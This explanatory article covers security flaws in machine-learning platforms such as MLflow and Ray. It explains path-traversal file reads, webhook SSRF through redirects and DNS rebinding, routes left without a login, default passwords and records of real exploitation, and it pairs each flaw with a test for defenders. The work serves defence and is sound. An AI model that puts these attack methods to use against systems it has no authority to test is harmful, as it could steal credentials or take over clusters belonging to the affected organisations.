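# Security testing of machine-learning infrastructure: known exploits, exposed services and scanners for MLflow, Ray and similar platforms

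## The parts of a machine-learning platform and what each one trusts

An organisation uses an MLOps platform to track, train, store, deploy and monitor its machine-learning models. The name combines "machine learning" and "operations", following DevOps, the practice of building and releasing software through automated steps. Most of the platform consists of ordinary web servers, databases, job queues and file stores that exchange data over a network. Security testers look for ways that an outsider, or an insider with few rights, could read the platform's files, steal its keys, replace a model or run commands on its machines.

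*From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of machine-learning platforms by the security company JFrog, describes the usual life of a model. A data scientist chooses an algorithm, trains it on a dataset and stores the result. Engineers then either build the model into an application or put it on a server that answers requests. Many organisations automate this with a pipeline, a Python program that checks for new data, retrains the model, evaluates it and deploys it if it passes. An MLOps team might retrain its model every night because the data has changed, much as a DevOps team might rebuild its product every night because the source code has changed.

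### One model's route from notebook to gateway

Suppose a data scientist at a bank is building a model that flags suspicious card payments. Seven pieces of software handle the model or related requests on its way to production. Each one trusts some requests, meaning that it accepts them without further checks.

Work begins in a notebook, a web page where the user types code, runs it one block at a time and sees the output. The code runs on the machine that hosts the notebook server, which may be a laptop or a large shared computer. According to Jupyter, the project behind the best-known notebook software, anyone with access to its server can run arbitrary code. The server therefore requires a login by default. It generates a secret token when it starts and refuses requests without it. Administrators can set rules that allow some users to read but not run code, but until they do, every logged-in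 user can do everything. Any credentials the user keeps on that machine are at risk, and JFrog expects these to include a login for the model registry.

Each training attempt produces settings, scores and files, which a user's notebook sends to a tracking server. MLflow is one of the most popular open-source examples. Its server mainly accepts records over a web interface and stores them in a database, though it can also run background jobs. By default, it listens only on the address that a computer uses to reach itself, so other machines cannot connect. A team that wants to share the server has to open it to outside connections, and anyone who runs it in a container (a package that keeps a program and its files apart from the rest of the machine) typically has to do the same. Opening the server does not turn on a login. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* describes the login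 as a separate component, which the operator installs and names in the start command. If the operator opens the server but forgets to add the login, anyone who can reach the server has the same access as a colleague.

The large files, mainly the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), go to an artifact store. For a team this is often a storage bucket rented from a cloud provider. The bucket runs no code and gives access to anyone with a valid storage key, so its security depends largely on who holds the key. By default in MLflow, the tracking server holds the key and transfers files between users and the bucket. Our data scientist needs no key of her own, but anyone who can use the server can reach every artifact the server's key gives access to. The operator can instead give each client a key and let it contact the bucket directly, which reduces the server's load but puts keys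 on many laptops.

Training on several years of payments takes more than one computer, so a job scheduler spreads the work over a cluster. Ray, a common choice, runs whatever code is sent to its job interface, with the same access to data and cloud accounts as the cluster's machines. Ray's *Security* makes the operator responsible for providing a safe network and trusted code, and for using separate clusters for jobs that need isolation from each other. Open-source Ray enforced no login on its dashboard or programming interface until November 2025, according to Saglam (2025) in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Version 2.52.0 added an optional token check as an extra layer of protection, but Ray's maintainers still want the network closed.

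Once the model scores well enough, the data scientist enters it in the model registry, the versioned store from which production systems fetch models. In MLflow, the registry is part of the tracking server. Each new entry gives the model's name and a source, which is the location of its files. The server accepts any source unless the operator has set a pattern that sources must match. The model runs on the machines that fetch it, not in the registry, on the assumption that whoever wrote the entry had the right to do so. JFrog describes how an attacker could exploit that assumption by publishing an attractive model on a public site. When a data scientist loads the model, the attacker's code runs on her machine and uses her stored login to alter the models in the registry. Every server or colleague that fetches the latest version then runs the altered copy.

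An inference server loads the registered model and answers requests to it. In the bank's case, the payment system sends the details of a transaction and gets back a score. NVIDIA's Triton can serve many kinds of model through components called backends, some of which execute code stored alongside the model. This code has the file access, credentials and network connections of the process that runs it, and NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that Triton does not sandbox it. NVIDIA intends the server to run inside a trusted network, behind a proxy that checks callers, and by default Triton does not load or swap models once it is running. vLLM, an inference server for language models, can be set to require a key from callers. vLLM's *Security* explains that the key protects only URL paths that begin with /v1, and that other paths on the same server give access to the same model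 without it.

The bank may also use language models from outside companies, for example to write a short explanation of each flagged payment. Those requests pass through a gateway, a proxy that routes them to several providers and holds the bank's key for each. The gateway expects callers to present a key that it issued. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, encrypts the providers' keys in its database but leaves request logs and cached prompts in plain text. It derives the encryption key from a secret in the server's environment, or from the gateway's master key if the operator has set no separate secret. Someone who copies only the database gets readable logs and encrypted keys, but someone who can run commands on the gateway can probably also read the secret and decrypt the keys.

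Much of this design assumes that the network already blocks outsiders. JFrog doubts that many operators ensure this, because people tend to install a platform on their local network and expect it to come with access control. A closed network also doesn't stop requests from machines inside it, and several of the attacks below are designed to produce such requests.

### Terms for flaws and attacks

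A CVE is the public identifier that vendors, scanners and operators all use for the same disclosed vulnerability. For example, CVE-2024-7340 identifies a flaw in Weave, a toolkit from the company Weights & Biases for tracking applications built on language models.

The Weave flaw is a path traversal, in which the requested file path contains steps up through the folders that lead outside the folder the server is supposed to share. Weave had a check against this, but, as JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* explains, it compared the requested path with the permitted folder before resolving the upward steps, so a path that began in the permitted folder and ended elsewhere passed. On Weights & Biases' own server, a user with few rights could read a file of stored keys this way and become an administrator. Version 0.50.8 fixed the flaw. A test that requested a file outside the folder this way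 and expected a refusal would have caught it.

Deep Lake, a database for AI data, had a flaw (CVE-2024-6507) that could lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. The software inserted the name of a requested dataset into an operating-system command without filtering it, so any web application that let its users choose the name also let them add commands.

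Unsafe deserialization can lead to the same result. Programs often save an object to a file or send it as a message, then rebuild it later. This rebuilding, called deserialization, is unsafe if it lets the data run code. Python's pickle format, which many model files use, is the standard example because a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses that only the server can reach. vLLM can fetch images from links that callers supply, so a caller could supply a link to an internal address unless the operator restricts the permitted sites. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-71211* records a similar flaw in MLflow's gateway, which sent requests to any address a user had stored and returned the full reply. An obvious target is the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which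 a cloud machine reads its temporary credentials. If the service answers the forged request and the server passes the answer on, the attacker gets the machine's credentials and can, for instance, open the artifact store.

DNS translates hostnames into numeric addresses. In a DNS rebinding attack, an attacker who controls a hostname changes the address behind it after it has passed a security check. For example, once the data scientist opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker can point the site's name at the data scientist's own computer. A script on the page can then talk to the tracking server running there, because the browser identifies the site by its name, which has not changed. This lets an outsider attack a server that accepts connections only from its own machine. Since version 3.5.0, MLflow has blocked this attack by checking the hostname in each request against a list of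 permitted names.

A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. Scores for the same flaw can differ, depending on the scorer's judgment. MLflow's login component came with a fixed administrator password in a configuration file, and OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, has two entries for the problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) gives it 7.3, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-421* (2026) gives it 9.8. Both scorers judged the attack easy, possible over a network and open to someone without an account, but the first rated the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability as low and the second rated it as high.

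The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, or tried to use, in real attacks. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update, to be listed. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do attacks on a honeypot, a decoy service set up to record attacks. Scanning and published demonstration code do not count. An MLflow flaw with a CVE and a patch could therefore qualify after an attacker tried to exploit it on a honeypot, but not if researchers had only demonstrated that it works. A flaw without a CVE is not listed, even if it is widely exploited.

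### Inherent and implementation weaknesses

That last condition matters because some of the most dangerous behaviour in these platforms has no CVE. JFrog examined six popular open-source platforms and divided the weaknesses it found into two kinds, inherent and implementation. Inherent weaknesses come from the formats and processes a product is built on. For example, a product that runs submitted code by design will also run an attacker's code. Implementation weaknesses are missing or incorrect checks, such as Weave's path comparison. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0545* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another case, in which MLflow's job routes answered requests without a login even when the operator had turned the login on. JFrog expects developers to assign identifiers to implementation weaknesses and patch them. Inherent weaknesses usually have no identifier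 or patch, so operators may not know about them.

JFrog uses a hypothetical Python library to explain why nobody issues a CVE for an inherent weakness. The library has a function that unpickles data, so it will run hostile code if someone gives it a hostile file. But Python's documentation warns about pickle, the function's name also warns users by making clear that it unpickles data, and its author could hardly make it safe without removing what it does, so the user is responsible for taking care.

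The argument works for the imaginary function but less well for one of JFrog's real examples, the Datasets library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and data. When a user loaded a dataset by name, the library would by default also run a Python script from the dataset's page. JFrog classed this as an inherent weakness, but the loading function's name doesn't suggest that it runs a stranger's script, and JFrog itself remarks that an engineer could easily not know. Hugging Face also patched the weakness without removing the feature. In version 2.20.0, released about two months before JFrog published, the script runs only if the user sets an explicit flag.

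The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), however, advise the organisations that issue identifiers to treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented, non-default changes made by an authorised user. By that standard, the old Datasets library had a vulnerability and the new one does not, because the old one ran a dataset's script by default and the new one runs the same script only if the user agrees.

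JFrog's other category, implementation flaws, has a similar problem. Flaws in this category should get a CVE and a patch, and JFrog counts missing logins among them, but it reports that most of the missing logins it knows of have no CVE. In their default configuration, three of the platforms it studied (Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow) let anyone on the network run code through the pipeline feature, which is meant to run code. Whether the missing login is a flaw or a documented condition of use is disputed, including by Ray's maintainers.

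The distinction is still useful to a tester, mainly because it shows what some scanners miss. A scanner that works from a list of CVEs will find implementation weaknesses that someone has reported, but it will not flag a fully updated server that runs any job it receives. To find that problem, a tester has to check what the installed product executes and who can submit work to it under its current settings.

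### What a count of critical flaws can show

JFrog also argued that MLOps platforms are immature. In the two years before its 2024 talk, MLflow had 15 critical CVEs, while Jenkins, a long-established DevOps server, had two. JFrog's slides from the Black Hat security conference also list high-severity CVEs, 23 for MLflow and nine for Jenkins, bringing the totals to 38 and 11. JFrog's explanation is that the platforms are new and that AI experts are seldom security experts.

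The count does not establish this, though it may well be right, because researchers find flaws where they look. JFrog, which sells software that scans models for malicious code, spent a few months searching machine-learning projects and found 22 vulnerabilities in 15 of them. The same effort spent on a neglected area of DevOps might also have turned up flaws. The CVE Program lets research groups and companies that run bug bounties (rewards for reported flaws) issue CVE identifiers themselves, so a burst of interest in one product can quickly produce a burst of CVEs.

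Which software stands out as vulnerable depends heavily on the sample. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and found vulnerabilities most prominent in the programming libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV and the notebook software Notebook. They did not single out MLflow, which was JFrog's chief example two years later.

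What counts as one CVE is also loosely defined. Under the CVE Program's rules, two flaws should get separate identifiers if developers could fix them independently, and an incomplete fix can get a new identifier. One badly repaired function can therefore appear in the total several times. Whether a flaw is rated "critical" depends on who scores it. MLflow's default password, for example, has one entry above the threshold and another well below it. A low total is also poor evidence of safety, because a platform that runs anyone's code by design may collect fewer CVEs than one whose developers added a login and made mistakes in it.

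The figures show only that MLflow had at least 15 flaws that someone rated critical, including some that allowed remote code execution without a login, in software that people could download and run. Anyone who operated MLflow in those years had many urgent updates to install. The figures end in mid-2024, before MLflow added its protection against DNS rebinding and the 2026 flaws mentioned above appeared, and they don't show which holes are open in the version an operator is running now.

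## MLflow: file access, forged requests and routes left without a login

When a user registers a model through MLflow's web page, the browser fills in the model's source, which is the location of its files. The page doesn't show this field, but anyone who can send requests to the server can set it themselves. In early 2023, MLflow accepted a folder on the server's disk as a source and then let the person who set it download files from that folder.

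### Reading files from the server's disk

*Hacking AI* (2023) describes how the security company Protect AI found this flaw (CVE-2023-1177). The researchers installed MLflow, routed their browser through a program that logs every request, and clicked through the pages. They noticed the hidden source field and set it to the location of a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to a machine remotely. The server repeated the new location in its reply, but the page showed nothing useful. The log, however, contained a failed request to an undocumented download route.

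The documented download route took a path inside an experiment's folder and rejected paths that led outside it. The researchers had tried to get around that check and failed. The undocumented route served the files of registered models. It looked up a file by name in the model's source folder, without checking for paths that led outside the folder. Such a check would not have helped, because an attacker could choose the source folder and didn't need to leave it. The attack took two requests. The first registered a model version with a folder on the server as its source, and the second asked for a file in that folder by name.

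An outsider could use this to read any file that the account running MLflow could read. Protect AI considered SSH keys and cloud credentials the most valuable targets, and expected to find cloud credentials on many servers because MLflow usually keeps its artifacts in a cloud bucket. With either, the attacker could log in elsewhere and run commands, so a file-reading flaw could lead to remote code execution. GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), an entry in a public database of flaws in software packages, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. The flaw affected operators who ran MLflow's own server without limiting who could query it. The managed versions on Databricks and Azure Machine Learning do not use the affected commands.

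MLflow's developers responded within weeks, but their first repair blocked only sources that began at the top of the file system. Protect AI's second *Hacking AI* article (2023) recounts what followed. Four days after the flaw became public, a member of huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty programme for AI software, got past the repair by adding a dot to the path. The dot stands for the current folder, so the path still led to the same place but no longer matched the pattern that MLflow rejected. In April, another researcher took a source on a remote file store and appended steps up to its parent folders, which exposed other files on that store but not on MLflow's own disk.

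In November, Protect AI (2023) reported another way for outsiders to read files through the download route, along with a flaw that let them overwrite files on the server. An attacker could use the second flaw to add their own key to the server's list of accepted SSH keys and then log in. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists several variations from 2024. In some, the attacker put the upward steps after a # or a semicolon, in parts of the address that MLflow did not check. In another, the attacker encoded the path twice. MLflow checked the path after decoding it once, then decoded it again before deleting the folder it named.

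In each of these cases, MLflow's check and the code that opened or deleted the file interpreted the same text differently. Adding another forbidden character to the check blocks one variation but leaves others possible. A more reliable fix would determine which folder the operating system will actually open, then compare it with the permitted one. Weave's path check, described earlier, failed because it made this comparison too early.

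The source field led to another vulnerability in 2026, this time because MLflow could be made to skip the check. By then the registry also stored prompts, the instructions that an application sends to a language model. According to Debian's security tracker entry *CVE-2026-2614*, a request to register a model version could carry a tag marking it as a prompt. MLflow then accepted any source, presumably because a prompt has no model files to locate. The download route served files from that source without checking whether the entry was a prompt, so an outsider without a login could again read any file on the server that MLflow could read.

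A tester could have found both this flaw and the 2023 original with one routine. It registers a forbidden source under every kind of entry the registry accepts, then tries to download a harmless marker file through every route that serves files. MLflow should refuse both the registration and the download. Testing the download separately matters because the database may already contain a forbidden source from before an upgrade.

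### A login that covered part of the server

Outsiders could exploit the file-reading flaws largely because MLflow runs without a login by default. Operators who turned on the login had a different problem, an authentication bypass listed as CVE-2026-2652 in MITRE's official CVE record, *Authentication Bypass in mlflow/mlflow* (2026).

Some routes were left without a login because MLflow's server uses two web frameworks, which are libraries that pass each request to the function that answers it. Older routes use Flask and newer ones use FastAPI. Each framework checks logins in its own way, so protecting the Flask routes did not protect the FastAPI ones. MLflow's developers had written a separate permission check for FastAPI, but it covered only paths that begin with /gateway/, which belong to MLflow's gateway for language models.

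Suppose an outsider requests the list of jobs from a server with login turned on. The job routes are new, so FastAPI handles the request. Before FastAPI answers, the permission code looks up the validator for the requested path, which is the code that decides whether the caller may use it. The lookup function recognises only the gateway paths, so it returns nothing for the job list. The permission code takes the missing validator to mean that the path is unrestricted, and the server sends the outsider the list.

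The same thing happened on the route that receives traces, the records of what an AI application did. CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026) argues that this was worse than having no login at all, because an administrator who saw the login prompt in a browser would reasonably conclude that it protected the whole server. The administrator might indeed then open the server to a wider network, but an attacker could still reach fewer routes than on a server with no login.

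MLflow's developers fixed the flaw by adding the missing checks to the FastAPI routes. A safer general rule is to refuse any request for which the server finds no validator, because legitimate users will then notice a forgotten route and report it. To test for this kind of flaw, testers can list every route from both frameworks, call each one without credentials and check that all but a short list of deliberately public routes refuse the request. Checking only that the home page requires a password would have missed this flaw. Testers need to repeat the full test with each release, because developers keep adding routes.

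### What an outsider could do with jobs and traces

An outsider could use the job routes to list jobs, read their results, cancel them and submit new ones. Whether this allows remote code execution depends on the operator's settings. For the related CVE-2026-0545, which covers the same routes, the operator must have turned on job execution and put at least one function on the list of permitted jobs, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The outsider can run only those functions, so they can run commands on the server only if a permitted function does something like run shell commands or change files.

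Huntr scored CVE-2026-0545 at 9.1. Red Hat, which ships some of the affected code in its OpenShift AI product, scored it at 8.1. Red Hat judged the attack harder to carry out than huntr did, but thought it could disrupt the service more. CrowdSec claims that attackers can trivially take over exposed servers. That holds for a server that permits a dangerous job, but not for one where job execution is off. If a server permits only harmless jobs, outsiders could still flood the queue or read other people's results. Red Hat's workaround for operators who can't upgrade immediately is to turn job execution off.

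The trace route needed no such settings. A trace records the steps an AI application took to answer one request, such as the prompt, the calls to a model and the replies. Teams read traces to find faults, and many also score them to judge whether the application works well enough to keep using. CVE-2026-2652 let outsiders add made-up traces to an experiment.

At the bank, engineers might review traces from the language model that explains flagged payments. If an outsider added several thousand invented traces with accurate explanations, the measured error rate would fall even though the model was making as many mistakes as before. Invented failures could raise the rate and lead the engineers to withdraw a good version. CrowdSec warns that false traces corrupt the evidence a business uses to judge its AI system, but reports no case of this. MITRE describes only the addition of traces, so the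 genuine ones would probably remain in the database. The engineers could look for false traces by comparing each one with the application's own logs, if they kept those logs somewhere MLflow could not write to.

Other flaws let logged-in users exceed their permissions. GitLab lists one in which any logged-in user, including one explicitly denied access to an experiment, could read its traces and attach assessments, which are ratings of answer quality. Before version 2.10.1, a user with only edit permission on an experiment could delete its artifacts. In versions up to 3.10.1, a user could upload a model description file containing a hidden script. The script ran in the browser of any colleague who viewed the file and could act on MLflow with that colleague's rights. Testing only as an administrator and an anonymous visitor would miss all of these flaws. The test also needs at least one ordinary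 account that can access one experiment but not another.

Outsiders could also log in as the administrator if the operator had kept MLflow's default administrator password (CVE-2026-2635, the flaw whose two scores differ widely). INCIBE notes that the attacker can then run code with the administrator's rights. An upgrade may not remove the password from an existing installation, so a tester should try it against the running server. According to a 2025 advisory in GitLab's list, version 2.18 also let an administrator create an account without a password.

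### Webhooks: checking one address and contacting another

A webhook is a web address that a server contacts when something happens. The bank might give MLflow the address of its deployment system, so that MLflow sends a message there whenever someone registers a new model version. Because MLflow sends these requests from inside the bank's network to an address that a user entered, webhooks can be used for SSRF. MLflow also has a test function that immediately sends a sample message and shows the user the reply, so an attacker can read what an internal service sends back.

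At first, MLflow did not check webhook addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) records that a user could enter the address of an internal service or the cloud metadata service, and MLflow would contact it. GitLab describes the attacker as someone with a login and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1. However, Endor Labs' *MLflow*, which reproduces MLflow's advisory on a later flaw, explains that the permission checks for webhooks are part of the optional login component, so anyone who can reach a default server can create and test a webhook without logging in.

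MLflow's developers then added a URL check. It accepted only https URLs, looked up the hostname and rejected the URL if any resulting IP address was not public. MLflow repeated the check before every delivery. A user who entered an internal address directly got an error, so the fix would have appeared to work in a simple test.

The repair had two gaps, which together became CVE-2026-64849. The first is that MLflow doesn't check the destination of redirects, which are replies that send the caller to another address. An attacker sets up a public website and registers it as a webhook. MLflow looks up the site's name, finds a public address and approves it. When MLflow contacts the site, the site replies with a redirect to an internal address, such as the cloud metadata service's. MLflow follows the redirect, and the test function returns the internal service's reply to the attacker. The https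 rule doesn't apply to the redirect either, so the attacker can also reach internal services that use unencrypted connections.

The type of redirect determines what the attacker can do. An ordinary redirect makes MLflow fetch a page, which is enough to read credentials. Two other types make MLflow resend its original message to the new address. Some internal management services act on any message sent to the right address, and the advisory gives examples that would stop a container or shut down an application.

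The other gap is DNS rebinding, which exploits a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. MLflow looked up the hostname once for the check and again for the connection, without comparing the results. An attacker who controls the hostname could give a public address for the first lookup and an internal one for the second. The advisory treats the redirect as the more reliable method, probably because it requires no precise timing.

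The list of permitted hostnames that MLflow added in version 3.5.0 does not stop this, because it blocks rebinding attacks that arrive through a user's browser, and here MLflow itself sends the request. Version 3.9.0 later allowed another kind of browser attack, according to GitLab's list. It added an assistant that was supposed to accept requests only from the user's own machine, but a malicious page could reach it through the user's browser, change its settings to give it full access and have it run commands.

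In version 3.15.0, MLflow's developers moved the check to the point of connection. MLflow now opens a connection and checks the IP address at the other end before sending any data. If the address is not public, MLflow closes the connection. Every redirect opens a new connection, so the check covers redirects too. Rebinding no longer bypasses the check because MLflow examines the address it has reached, regardless of what an earlier lookup returned.

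Within weeks, researchers had found ways around this check too. An address in the newer internet format, IPv6, can contain one in the older format, IPv4, and some networks use these combined addresses to pass traffic between the two systems. MLflow's check classified only the IPv6 address as a whole, so it could label the address public even when the IPv4 address inside was internal. MLflow received four separate reports of such bypasses. Version 3.16.0 extracts the inner address before classifying it.

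| Stage | What MLflow checked | What MLflow could contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before the address check (CVE-2026-2393) | Nothing | Any address the user entered |
| Address check, with a redirect (CVE-2026-64849) | The public address of the webhook's website | The internal address in the website's redirect |
| Address check, with DNS rebinding (CVE-2026-64849) | The result of the first lookup | The result of the second lookup |
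| Connection check in 3.15.0 | The address at the other end of each connection, taken as a whole | Public addresses, and some internal IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 ones |
| Connection check in 3.16.0 | The same address, after extracting any IPv4 address inside it | Public addresses |

To check for the redirect flaw, a tester can place a decoy service on the staging network and register a webhook whose URL redirects to it. If the decoy records a request, the protection has failed. A second test uses a hostname whose address changes between lookups, and a third uses the combined addresses if the network supports them. The decoy's log is better evidence than MLflow's error message, because MLflow may report an error after it has already contacted the internal address.

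The person who reported the flaw had no cloud machine to test on, so they put a dummy secret on the same computer as MLflow 3.13.0 and retrieved it through a redirect. This showed that an outsider could read replies from internal services. Whether an outsider could get credentials from the cloud metadata service in the same way depends on how the operator has set up that service.

MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) calls the test function unauthenticated and scores the flaw at 9.3. Rapid7 (2026) adds that this is true only if the operator has not turned on the login, and that the flaw does not bypass the login. Much of the gap between this score and the original flaw's 7.1 comes from assuming the login is off, and the rest comes from whether the scorer counted harm to systems other than MLflow. Both scorers gave the same ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. On a server with a login,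 any ordinary user could probably still carry out the attack, as could an outsider who knew the unchanged default password.

### Which version contains which repair

Operators usually check whether a server is safe by comparing its version number with the fixed version in an advisory. For MLflow, advisories for the same vulnerability sometimes list different fixed versions.

| Flaw | Version given as fixed |
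|---|---|
| CVE-2023-1177, reading files through the source field | 2.2.1 |
| Later 2023 bypasses of that repair | 2.2.3 or 2.3.1 |
| CVE-2026-2393, webhooks with no address check | 3.9.0 or 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2614, reading files through the prompt tag | 3.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-2652, FastAPI routes without a login | 3.10.0 or 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-0545, job routes without a login | None given |
| CVE-2026-64849, redirects and DNS rebinding | 3.15.0, or 3.16.0 on networks that use combined addresses |

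Protect AI tested version 2.2.3, found that the first of the 2023 bypasses no longer worked, and considered both fixed by then. The follow-up advisory in OSV, which describes a flaw very similar to CVE-2023-1177, applies to every version before 2.3.1. Protect AI may have been right about the bypasses it knew of, while a similar flaw remained unfixed for another release or two.

GitLab lists 3.9.0 as the version that fixed the original webhook flaw, but according to MLflow's later advisory, the address check first shipped in 3.10.0. The safer assumption is 3.10.0, since MLflow's developers are more likely to know when they released their own code. This matters little in practice because both versions are vulnerable to the redirect attack.

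GitLab's *CVE-2026-2652* (2026) gives two fixed versions for the missing login, 3.10.0 in the description and 3.11.0 in the field for fixed versions. Someone reading the description would consider a 3.10.0 server fixed, but a scanner that relies on the field would report it as vulnerable. CrowdSec recommends 3.11.0 where possible because it is the first version the GitHub advisory lists as unaffected.

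The record for CVE-2026-0545 names no fixed version and lists the "latest" MLflow as affected. But version 3.10.0 should have fixed the flaw, because it added a login for the FastAPI routes, including the job routes, six weeks before huntr published the record on 3 April 2026. The wording may date from when the flaw was first reported, since huntr reserved the identifier on 1 January. A scanner that relies on this record would flag every version of MLflow, including later releases. Testers can easily check a staging copy with the login turned on by requesting the job list without credentials and seeing whether MLflow rejects the request.

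No version number in the table is higher than 3.16.0, so an operator running that version need not decide which advisory is right. The disagreements matter more to a team that must stay on an older version, perhaps because another product depends on it, and needs to know which attacks still work against it.

### Attacks in July and August 2026

MLflow's developers fixed CVE-2026-2652 on 18 February 2026 and released the fix two days later, but the CVE was not public until 15 May. For almost three months, attackers could have learned of the flaw from MLflow's code changes before operators who relied on CVE lists knew about it. CrowdSec, a security company that gathers reports of attacks from its users' servers, began looking for attempts to exploit the flaw on 24 June and recorded the first on 20 July. It can't rule out attacks before 24 June.

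Over the next 17 days, CrowdSec logged 352 signals, its term for individual detections, from 129 internet addresses. That is about 21 a day across its whole network and fewer than three per address. At most 26 addresses were active on any one day. CrowdSec classes this as limited exploitation but warns that the attacks were increasing, citing a peak at the end of the period. The busiest day had 67 signals, nearly a fifth of the total, but one busy day after two quiet weeks is weak evidence of a trend.

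The number of attackers is also unknown. The addresses were mostly in the Netherlands, Singapore, the United States, Ireland and Czechia, which CrowdSec attributes to the use of rented cloud servers. One person can rent many servers, so a handful of people could account for all 129 addresses. CrowdSec found that the targets were often small offices and commercial firms, most commonly in Germany and France, though this may partly reflect who uses CrowdSec. A signal is not proof that the target ran a vulnerable version of MLflow or that the attacker got in.

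CrowdSec's figures for the attackers' aims need even more caution and are best read as guesses. It assigns 79% of attempts to taking over infrastructure, 17% to preparing for ransomware and 5% to stealing data. According to CrowdSec, though, the public scanner template for this flaw sends a single request for the job list. A thief, a ransomware gang and a researcher could all send that same request. CrowdSec must have inferred the aims from something else, perhaps from earlier activity by the same addresses, but it does not explain how.

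Attackers took up the webhook flaw much faster. One researcher reported it privately to MLflow's developers on 12 June, and another, who had found it independently, reported it publicly on 26 June. The CVE record followed on 17 August. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* cites the security company watchTowr's finding that attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the CVE's assignment. By then, the flaw had been public for seven weeks. The CVE may have drawn attackers' attention to it, though watchTowr's honeypots could have missed earlier attempts.

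CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on 19 August, two days after the record appeared, and urged US federal agencies to install the update within two weeks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) passed on the warning the same day. A KEV listing is stronger evidence of attempted attacks than a high score, but it does not necessarily mean that any succeeded.

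Arghire quotes watchTowr as warning that attackers are using this flaw to extract cloud credentials and secrets. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), watchTowr's Yordan Ganchev cites evidence from honeypots around the world, where attackers tried to get credentials from well-known internal addresses. The attackers' aim is clearer here than in CrowdSec's data, because a request for the address that issues cloud credentials has few innocent explanations. But a honeypot holds no real credentials, and watchTowr did not say how many attackers it saw or name an organisation that had lost credentials.

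How much a real victim would lose depends on what its MLflow server is allowed to do. Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that an attacker with stolen credentials could reach storage, other workloads and the cloud account's controls if the permissions allow it. At the bank, MLflow needs only to read and write one storage bucket. If the bank has given the server an administrator's cloud account to save time, the same forged request could also expose the bank's customer records.

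## Ray: a job interface that runs what it is sent

Ray's job interface runs any command it receives, because its users need to run programs that Ray's developers could not have foreseen. By contrast, an outsider who reached MLflow's job routes could run only the functions that the operator had put on a list.

### How a cluster runs a job

A Ray cluster has a head node, which coordinates the work, and worker nodes, which do most of it. The head node also hosts the dashboard, web pages that show what the cluster is doing. The job interface shares the dashboard's network port.

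At the bank, the data scientist starts a training run by sending the job interface a command that launches her script. Ray starts the command as an ordinary process, normally on the head node. The script then uses Ray to run some of its functions on other machines, perhaps one for each year of payments. Ray's scheduler sends each function to a node with enough free processors and returns the results. A script can also specify the node where a function must run. Ray keeps the job's output and error messages and displays them on the dashboard.

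Ray doesn't check what the command does, and it probably couldn't, since a training script and a cryptocurrency miner both keep many processors busy for hours. Security therefore depends on who can send a job. Before version 2.52.0, Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach the interface over the network could send one.

The job can use the machine's data and cloud accounts, and it can also run functions on all the other nodes through the scheduler, so an attacker can control the whole cluster with one accepted request. According to SecurityWeek, many of the clusters that attackers broke into in 2023 and 2024 ran with root privileges, which give full control of a machine.

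### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

According to Protect AI's *ShadowRay*, Sierra Haex, an independent researcher, and Dan McInerney of Protect AI set aside an afternoon to look at Ray and found several serious flaws in less than an hour. Haex found the most important one, that Ray ran commands for people who had not logged in. Ray's maintainers classed the reports as informational, meaning that the reports described how Ray works rather than a defect, but quickly fixed most of the problems.

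Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, patched four of Ray's five CVEs but not CVE-2023-48022, the missing login. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Anyscale considers the missing login a design decision rather than a bug because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster. The official description of the flaw, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022*, notes that the vendor considers the report irrelevant because the documentation limits Ray's use to a strictly controlled network. VentureBeat quotes Anyscale as calling the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature".

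The best argument for Anyscale's position is that a login would not provide the isolation people need. Jobs on a cluster share machines, so anyone allowed to submit one job can probably interfere with the others. Ray's maintainers therefore tell operators to use separate clusters, and a login adds little once those clusters are on closed networks. In *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), Anyscale still describes every host and service inside the network boundary as, in effect, authorised to submit work.

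Operators can build such a boundary. Red Hat describes one for OpenShift AI, in which network rules block traffic from outside the Ray cluster, certificates authenticate the machines inside it, and users reach the dashboard through the platform's login. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray also requires a login. On this view, someone who connects an open-source cluster directly to the internet has ignored the instructions, and a patch to Ray can't correct that mistake.

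Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, argues the opposite. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Oligo's report on a later wave of attacks, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) point out that many users deploy Ray without following the warning. They count more than 200,000 exposed servers, some of them honeypots. Many other AI products contain Ray, so an operator may never have read its documentation or may not know it is running. Without a login, one firewall mistake gives an attacker control of the whole cluster.

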